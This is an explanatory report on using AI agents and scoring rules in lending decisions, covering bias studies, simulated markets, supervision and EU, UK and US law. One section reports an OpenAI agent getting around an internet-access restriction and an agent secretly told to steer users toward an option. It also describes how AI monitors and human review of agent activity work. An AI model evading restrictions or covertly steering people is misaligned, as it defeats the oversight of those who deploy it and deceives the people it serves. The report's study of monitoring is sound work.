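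An applicant could exploit an agent's inconsistency by applying again. If the agent approves a borderline file half the time, three independent attempts give the applicant an 87.5 percent chance of at least one approval. The lender could store the agent's first decision and return it whenever the same application comes back, though an applicant might get around that by changing a few words. Inconsistency is a disadvantage compared with a scoring rule, but perhaps not compared with human analysts, who also disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions.

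Random variation also makes it harder to check an agent for discrimination. Morla and colleagues wrote fictional profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients, and made six copies of each that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four language models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta, judged each copy separately, giving a yes or no and a score, which for loans was an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026.

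Nearly all of the apparent discrimination in an early draft of the study came from comparing a range of six scores with a range of two. The draft found that the spread of scores across the six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on an identical profile. Six random numbers usually cover a wider range than two. If a model's scores for one profile vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average, while six will span about 10.1 points, a ratio of 2.25 even if the names have no effect. A lender testing its own agent could easily make the same mistake.

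The corrected analysis covered 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. The researchers found no consistent difference between the groups in any of the lending or medical combinations. They did find a consistent difference in four hiring combinations, where applications with names suggesting White men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of these four, the model advanced 50 percent of applications with names suggesting White men and 65 percent of applications with names suggesting Black women. The study used only five names per group, so it can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.

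The lending result rules out large effects more convincingly than moderate ones. Depending on the model, the test had a 77 to 92 percent chance of detecting a shift 0.8 times as large as the model's own random variation, but only a 33 to 48 percent chance of detecting one 0.5 times as large. The study also tested only single responses to a prompt, in which no model looked anything up or carried out an action. A real agent could treat applicants differently at other points, for example by investigating some of them more thoroughly.

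The differences between models may matter more to lenders than the study's more prominent results. Anthropic's Haiku approved 94 percent of the loan profiles designed as borderline, while Meta's Llama approved 56 percent. On profiles designed as clear rejections, the figures were 36 and 12 percent. A lender that switched the model underneath its agent could substantially change its credit policy, even if it left the instructions alone.

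### Many agents, one menu

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how an irrelevant detail can affect many agents at once. Each market has 15 agents acting as borrowers, with five running on each of three small language models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). They own digital tokens that serve as collateral. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower can borrow to buy more tokens, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing.

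Li ran 12 pairs of markets. In one market of each pair, all the borrowers saw the three options in the same order. In the other, the order varied between borrowers. The order contained no information about which choice was better.

In markets where language models chose from menus that always listed borrowing first, debt rose by an average of 5,559 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar. Where repaying came first, it rose by 1,792 USDC. Li assigned the orders at random, and if order had no effect, only 2 of the 8,100 equally likely arrangements would have produced a result this extreme. When Li replaced the language models with three fixed rules, every market developed identically whatever the menu order.

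The market capped borrowing at 70 percent of the collateral's value, but this safeguard absorbed only part of the effect. Agents that saw borrowing first asked to borrow more and sold fewer tokens to repay their debts. The market's rules let through 41 percent of the difference in borrowing but 93 percent of the difference in repayment, because no rule required anyone to repay. A lender that limits one of its agent's actions could face a similar problem if the agent can reach the same result through another.

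The three models also contributed very unequally, although they were installed in equal numbers. Llama made most of the credit decisions, buying 86 percent of the tokens that borrowers bought on credit and making all the sales, while Qwen did not trade at all. An organisation that uses several models to avoid depending on any one of them should therefore count the decisions each one makes.

The simulated borrowers paid no interest, unlike real ones, and none defaulted. The main experiment also used small models, which may be more sensitive to menu order than larger ones. Li estimates that a sudden fall in token prices would have caused about four times as many losses in the markets that listed borrowing first, but chose that analysis after seeing the main results.

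Members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry experts that meets with the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have a similar worry about real firms. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they think speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make several firms fail in the same way even if their models differ. In Li's experiment, the shared dependency was the market and the way it presented choices, which was all the three models had in common.

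### What an agent could do about referrals

Much of the case for agents is that they could avoid some referrals. The plumber's file goes to an analyst only because a bank statement is missing, and getting the statement takes no special judgement.

Suppose a lender refers 200 of every 1,000 applications to analysts, 120 because of their risk and 80 because of problems with the data. An agent obtains the missing facts for 60 of the 80. Of these, 40 turn out to be clear approvals or rejections, and 20 fall in the review band. The analysts then have 160 files to review instead of 200, and fewer good applicants go elsewhere while they wait.

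Agents may also be able to use some soft information. At the Chinese lender where officers overruled the AI's rejections, it helped to learn that an applicant in a court case was the plaintiff. An agent that reads court records could learn this too, and it would have no home province to favour. But some information may come up only in a meeting, such as when an applicant mentions to an officer that a son is willing to help with the interest. An agent could also hold a conversation, though applicants might tell it less, or tell it whatever has worked for others.

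There is little evidence yet on whether agents request the right information. In one part of the AgentFairBench tests, models could request one more piece of information before deciding. In hiring, Llama did so in 42 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the group, and Haiku in 8 to 17 percent. Morla and colleagues never supplied the information, so the results show that models differ in how often they request it, but not whether receiving it improves their decisions.

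A lender could get much of the benefit by letting an agent gather the facts and a scoring rule decide. The plumber's completed file would then get the same answer every time. An employee could check the agent's work by comparing the income it recorded with the bank statement, which is much easier than checking an overall impression that she is reliable. But the rule would still leave out anything without a box on the form, including the reason for the court case.

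### Choosing a delegate for the cases it will get

Lenders usually send cases to a scoring rule according to a fixed policy. With a general-purpose agent, employees may choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice should affect how the agent works.

In their model, the person sees some facts about a case and the software sees others. If two cases look the same to her, she has to treat them alike, so she delegates by category and can't pick out the individual cases that the software would handle best. She also doesn't see the software's answer before handing over a case.

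Their simplest example is about setting credit limits. An officer can tell whether an applicant runs a shop or a building firm but can't see the payment record. The software has only the payment record. The four combinations of business type and payment record are equally common, and the right limits are as follows.

| | Weak payment record | Strong payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | $0 | $1,000 |
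| Builder | $0 | $10,000 |

If the officer decides alone, she does best to give every shop $500 and every builder $5,000. The most accurate software gives nothing to weak payers and $5,500 to strong ones, which is halfway between the $1,000 a strong shop should get and the $10,000 a strong builder should get. The officer will decide on the shops herself, because she is never wrong by more than $500 there, and delegate the builders to the software. Builders with strong records then get $5,500 when they should get $10,000.

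Now suppose the software gives every strong payer a $10,000 limit. That is right for every builder. It would be $9,000 too high for a shop, but the officer never sends the software any shops. The table shows the typical error, measured as the root-mean-square difference from the right limit.

| Software's limit for strong payers | Typical error, software alone | Typical error, officer and software |
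|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $3,180 | $2,280 |
| $10,000 | $4,500 | $350 |

The less accurate machine is the better delegate, so a lender that bought its software by comparing accuracy over all applicants would choose the wrong one. The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large, because a single limit for all strong payers becomes a worse compromise as the right limit for strong builders increases.

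The example also shows how delegation can go wrong later, because a good record is evidence only about the kinds of cases people delegated. After a year of perfect decisions about builders, the lender might trust the software with shops as well, and the software would then lend half of them $9,000 too much.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that no fast method can find the best delegate in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A natural shortcut is to release the most accurate version, see which cases people delegate, retrain the software on those, and repeat. In the example above, one round is enough. In other cases the process settles on a worse design, although in the researchers' simulations it usually came close to the best one when there were many features.

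A vendor may have a different goal. If it earns money whenever someone uses its agent, it will want people to delegate as many categories as possible. In the paper's model, the design that achieves this can make the combined decisions much worse. The model also assumes that the person knows which categories the software handles better than she does. An officer who has just started using an agent won't know this, and by the time she has learned, the vendor may have changed the agent.

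### Approving a rule and supervising an agent

A scoring rule keeps behaving the same way after a lender has checked it. Its results can still get worse when the economy changes, as some learned models' results apparently did in the pandemic, so the lender has to keep watching defaults. A lender that delegates to an AI agent also has to ask whether the agent has started behaving differently.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, at which several participants said the usual way of validating a model would not be sustainable as AI agents spread. Validation has traditionally concentrated on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Some participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

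Limits on an AI agent work best when they don't rely on the agent to follow them. An instruction never to offer more than $20,000 is weaker than a payment system that blocks any payment above that amount. A scoring rule needs no such limits because it can only return a score.

The lender also needs a record of each step the agent took, including what it read and whom it contacted. It can reconstruct a scoring rule's decision from the application and the version of the rule, but rerunning an agent may produce a different decision. Without a record made at the time, the lender may never find out what the agent did.

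Somebody has to keep checking a random sample of cases. If an analyst checks 300 and finds no serious errors, the lender can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 percent. At $50 a review, this costs $15,000. A lender with millions of applications can easily afford that, but one with 1,000 applications a year would have to review 30 percent of them.

The sample is also a poor guide to how the agent will behave after its model changes, and the lender may not control when that happens. AI Consortium members said that outside suppliers often introduce updates at short notice. A check that takes less work is to run the new version on old files and review only those where the answer changes. But some answers would have changed even without the update. If running the old version twice gives different answers on 50 of 1,000 files, then 60 changed answers under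 the new version are not much of a warning, while 200 are.

### What AI companies let their agents decide

The companies that build AI agents have probably delegated more to them than anyone else has. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these companies have handed AI research and development to their own agents. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and it considers doing the work, reviewing it, and making the important decisions separately.

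Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code the company adds to its own software. The company also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning the agent does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise it and approve the result.

People look at very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. This implies that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, and that people read about one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, the monitors pass between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 records of coding work to a person.

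These shares aren't comparable with a lender's automation rate, because many of the records must describe trivial tasks that nobody would want to review. The more serious problem is that the companies choose the 50 from the activity that the monitors found most suspicious, so the sample shows little about what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto its X-ray screens. Apollo has run tests like this on both companies' monitors, so it may benefit if they become standard. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers, however.

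Human review can also be too slow. When an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access in September 2026, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. If an incident set off 5,000 flags, reviewers clearing 50 a week would need almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

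People still make the most important decisions; senior staff, for example, decide whether to release a model. But if agents run the tests and write the summaries, the person who signs off may have only formal authority. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. It is hard to tell how much the agent influenced them without knowing how many would have chosen that option anyway.

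### What financial firms let agents decide

Financial firms use agents widely but give them little autonomy. The best recent evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80 percent of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most agents made recommendations, and a person made the decision. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, carry out trades or start payments.

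The survey relies on firms' own reports, and the firms that took part may not be typical. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey, so 2 percent is about two firms. Counting firms also gives a small insurer the same weight as a large bank, although ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of all the AI systems in the survey.

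Large trading firms appear to be just as cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Survey figures in the same article may help explain why. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms consider most important, but only 24 percent of firms say they understand such systems in depth, and 81 percent rely mainly on the supplier's assurances.

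The 2 percent figure is the share of firms with highly autonomous agents, not the share of financial decisions made by software. A scoring rule is not an agent. Software approved about 84 percent of the American car loans in Khoei's data, yet a lender that works this way could truthfully tell a survey that it has no autonomous agents. Financial firms have delegated far more authority to systems with no autonomy, such as scoring rules, than to autonomous agents.

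In the previous survey, in 2024, 55 percent of the ways firms used AI involved some automated decision-making and 2 percent were fully autonomous, according to Tech Monitor. The new 2 percent is a share of firms rather than uses, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed.

Figures from other sources are much higher. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy. That would mean about 58 percent of all firms had autonomous agents, compared with 2 percent in the regulators' survey. The two surveys covered different firms, but most of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that searches a company's files without asking permission has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad.

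Suppliers also have a reason to make AI seem unavoidable. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports a survey by Finastra, which sells software to banks, in which 99 percent of British financial firms used AI. The regulators found 86 percent. Neither figure measures how many decisions take effect without human review, since a firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings would count as an AI user in both.

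## What does the law require, and does required review change decisions?

Some laws restrict automated decisions, so a lender may have to involve a person even if it concludes that its software decides better than its analysts. Other laws allow automation but make it more expensive. A law can also make it profitable to employ a reviewer who never changes a decision.

Without a new law, the lender in the earlier example automates, because the software earns it $600 per application and the analyst earns it $590 after her pay. If a law adds $15 to the cost of each automated decision, for notices, records and appeals, the software earns only $585 and the lender goes back to the analyst. But if the law treats a decision as human whenever an employee signs it, the lender could instead pay a clerk $4 per application to accept every software recommendation. The lender would then earn $596, and applicants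 would get the same answers as they would from software alone. The analyst becomes the best choice only if the lender expects penalties of more than $6 for each application the clerk signs.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

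Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent must be freely given, so a lender that relies on it also needs another way to handle applicants who refuse.

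The exceptions matter because reviewing cases on request costs much less than reviewing every case. Suppose the software would refuse 1,000 applicants and each review costs $50. Without an exception, a person has to review all 1,000 cases, which costs the lender $50,000. If an exception allows review on request and 5 percent of the applicants ask, the lender pays $2,500. The applicants who ask may also be the ones with new information, such as proof that a listed debt belongs to somebody else, but people who don't know their rights will not ask.

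If no exception applies, the lender must have someone review even the applications it considers hopeless, and it also has a financial reason to want that reviewer to be passive. The hypothetical lender in the section on the cost of review should refuse anyone with a 30 percent risk of default. If its analysts reviewed those applicants and it followed their decisions, it would lose $285 per application, including the analysts' pay. If they signed the refusals without reading them, it would lose only the cost of their time.

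### When the score is already the decision

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

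The Wiesbaden court that heard her case found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. On those facts, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it.

Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants could be denied their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank generally could not because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

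The ruling turns on what determines the outcome in practice, not only on who has formal authority. Suppose one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another has analysts who look for further evidence and approve 30 of every 100. The ruling fits the first bank much better, even if an employee signs every refusal at both. But the judges set no percentage at which a bank counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A credit agency's legal position also depends on how its customers use its scores, which it may not be able to observe.

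The ruling did not end credit scoring. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. It had already expressed doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its production.

### A reform that is not yet law

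It is unclear what "necessary" means in the contract exception. A lender could nearly always pay an analyst to decide, so a strict reader might conclude that automation is never necessary for a loan. The European Commission proposed to settle this in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

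Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) that companies could then justify automation by how they had designed their service. For example, a lender that promises an answer in one second could argue that only software can keep that promise, while a lender that promises an answer in two days could not.

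National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been less keen than the Commission to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes from an early Council text. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes the May 2026 draft as a compromise. That draft rewrote the article but kept the "right not to be subject" wording, and moved the point about necessity to a recital, which can influence interpretation but isn't binding. It also asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, to specify criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz regrets the Council's changes, and the think tank for which he wrote had lobbied for several of the Commission's reforms.

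The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two sides reach a deal, the existing Article 22 applies, and the meaning of "necessary" remains in doubt.

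### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

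None of this requires a person to examine each loan. A lender could assign trained staff to watch thousands of automated decisions and intervene when something looks wrong. The Act therefore makes automation more expensive but doesn't forbid it, and Article 22 still determines whether an individual applicant gets a human review.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says it took effect on 27 July. The new date for the category that includes credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. European lenders therefore have more than a year before they must meet the Act's oversight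 duties, but the GDPR already applies to the same decisions.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions. It must tell people about the decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

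A British lender can therefore automate all its ordinary refusals and keep only enough analysts to handle complaints. It also has less reason to pay a clerk just to sign decisions so that they count as human, because this may save it only a few dollars per application.

Lenders still have a reason to claim that a person made a decision, because doing so avoids the safeguards too. The Act addresses this by treating a decision as automated unless a person had *meaningful* involvement. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation has to consider how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) produced the decision. But the Act does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system, so regulators and courts will have to work out what counts.

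### American lenders must give reasons

American federal credit law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give many rejected applicants specific reasons. Cobalt Intelligence's *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents* explains that these reasons must accurately reflect the factors that led to the decision. The duty also covers business applicants. Lenders generally owe a fuller notice to businesses with revenue of $1 million or less, while larger businesses generally have to request the reasons in writing.

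The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot avoid this duty by claiming its model is too complex to explain. Those statements are guidance, but the duty comes from the regulation.

This rule gives a lender no reason to hire a nominal reviewer. Even if a clerk signs a refusal that software produced, the lender still has to state what drove it, and the clerk's agreement doesn't count as a reason. The rule has more effect on the choice of software, because a lender can get accurate reasons more easily from a scoring rule than from a learned model, and more reliably than from an AI agent. This is another reason to use an agent only to gather the facts.

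Analysts can also misreport their reasons. An analyst who dislikes an applicant's accent may write that his income was too low, and the lender can't check this by rerunning her judgement on an altered file, as it can with software.

### American guidance that leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They ask banks to test a model, usually before its first use, to compare its predictions with what happened, and to monitor its performance as conditions change.

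They also recommend "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. The experts need relevant knowledge, independence and enough standing in the bank to do this. Because they examine the model rather than individual applicants, they could find a badly placed cut-off that an analyst reading one file at a time would miss.

The guidance defines models as complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The agencies exclude fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance therefore probably covers a bank's scorecard with statistically estimated weights, but not a points system that relies only on its managers' judgement. The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

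The table shows how the main rules treat three systems that decide whether to lend to an individual.

| | EU and UK data-protection law | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US duty to give reasons | US model-risk guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points system written by hand | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Learned model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
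| AI agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The exclusion of agents changes less than it might seem to, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk-management duties still apply to agents. A bank that uses an agent therefore has fewer official instructions to follow, but also has no agreed standard to cite if something goes wrong. The agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, but had not done so by 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

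If a lending process uses an agent to collect an applicant's income data and a learned model to score it, the guidance covers the model and the quality of its data, but not the agent. A bank that validated only the model could miss a data collection error that caused a bad decision.

### Green's case against required oversight

Laws that require human review depend on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people often cannot do what the policies require. A government can then justify a flawed system by pointing to its human reviewer, even though she corrects few of its errors. If the system does harm, she may be blamed instead of the officials who chose it.

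Some of Green's evidence comes from his experiments with Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online participants predicted how criminal defendants and loan applicants would behave, with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made their predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. A reviewer who cannot make these judgments has no sound basis for choosing which recommendations to reverse.

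Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Some of them decided on government loans for home improvements, where the aim is to help people as well as to avoid defaults. Seeing a risk assessment made these participants more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. Their predictions improved, but the change in priorities counteracted the benefit. A reviewer who is free to depart from a recommendation may therefore still give too much weight to the one thing it measures.

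Green wrote about governments. A private lender has more reason to want errors corrected, at least when it loses money on a bad loan. But it may never find out that it refused a good applicant, so Green's criticism seems strongest for refusals, which are also the decisions data-protection law is most concerned with.

A human reviewer may still reassure the public. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios, and valued people's ability to consider context and things that numbers leave out. The study did not test whether human decision-makers do this. An organisation with a nominal reviewer could benefit from the public's preference without providing the judgement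 that participants valued.

### When reviewers do catch errors

The participants in Green and Chen's experiments were not professionals and had only a short description of each case. Experienced staff with other sources of information may do better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers at a child-welfare hotline who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

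This is close to an ideal test, because the errors were real and the workers did not know that anyone would study them. The workers could often tell that something was wrong, though the test does not show that they caught most of the errors. They also had information that did not depend on the score, including what the caller had told them. A loan officer who sees only a score and a recommendation has no such information. At the Chinese lender, however, officers met applicants for half an hour, and they approved many loans that the AI had advised rejecting.

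The two sets of results are consistent if a reviewer's value depends on her working conditions. She needs time to read the file, facts that the software lacks or may have got wrong, and the authority to change the result without harming her career. The AI Act requires competence, training and authority, which meets some of these needs. Green would also require a public body to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and would then submit that case to democratic review.

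### Checking that a review is real

After the SCHUFA ruling, the simplest evidence of whether staff make the decisions is how often they override the software. A bank whose staff almost never depart from a score will find it hard to argue that they make the decisions. But a bank could produce a respectable override rate by telling staff to reverse a few decisions at random.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed |
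|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 3% | 20 | 10 |
| Reverses 30 at random | 3% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who reverses decisions at random can have the same override rate as one who reads the files, and does more harm than one who accepts every automated decision. A regulator that set a minimum override rate could therefore make decisions worse. It would learn more by checking the results of overrides, such as whether borrowers the software would have refused repaid their loans, though this works only when the reviewer approved the loan.

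The time spent on each case can show that an officer could not have properly reviewed it. An officer who signs 200 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If she spent half an hour on each, she could finish at most 16. A log of which documents she opened adds some detail. But an officer can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, so a long average time is weak evidence of careful review.

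Planting wrong recommendations among the reviewer's normal cases comes closest to measuring what she contributes. If the organisation makes up the files, no real applicant suffers when she misses one. Ten such files can be enough to expose a reviewer who approves every recommendation, because one who catches half of all errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests. Estimating her detection rate takes more files, and even 100 would leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

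The test also needs made-up files with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everybody would get a perfect score. The planted errors should be rare. If a tenth of her files suddenly contain mistakes, she will probably look harder than usual, and the test will overstate how well she normally reviews files.

The kind of error planted in a test of reviewers matters as much as the number. A test that plants only typing mistakes and missing payslips will show whether reviewers notice those, but it would not have exposed Robodebt's faulty averaging rule. A useful test would also include files where the software has applied its rule correctly but the rule gives the wrong answer, and would check whether the reviewer can get the rule changed.
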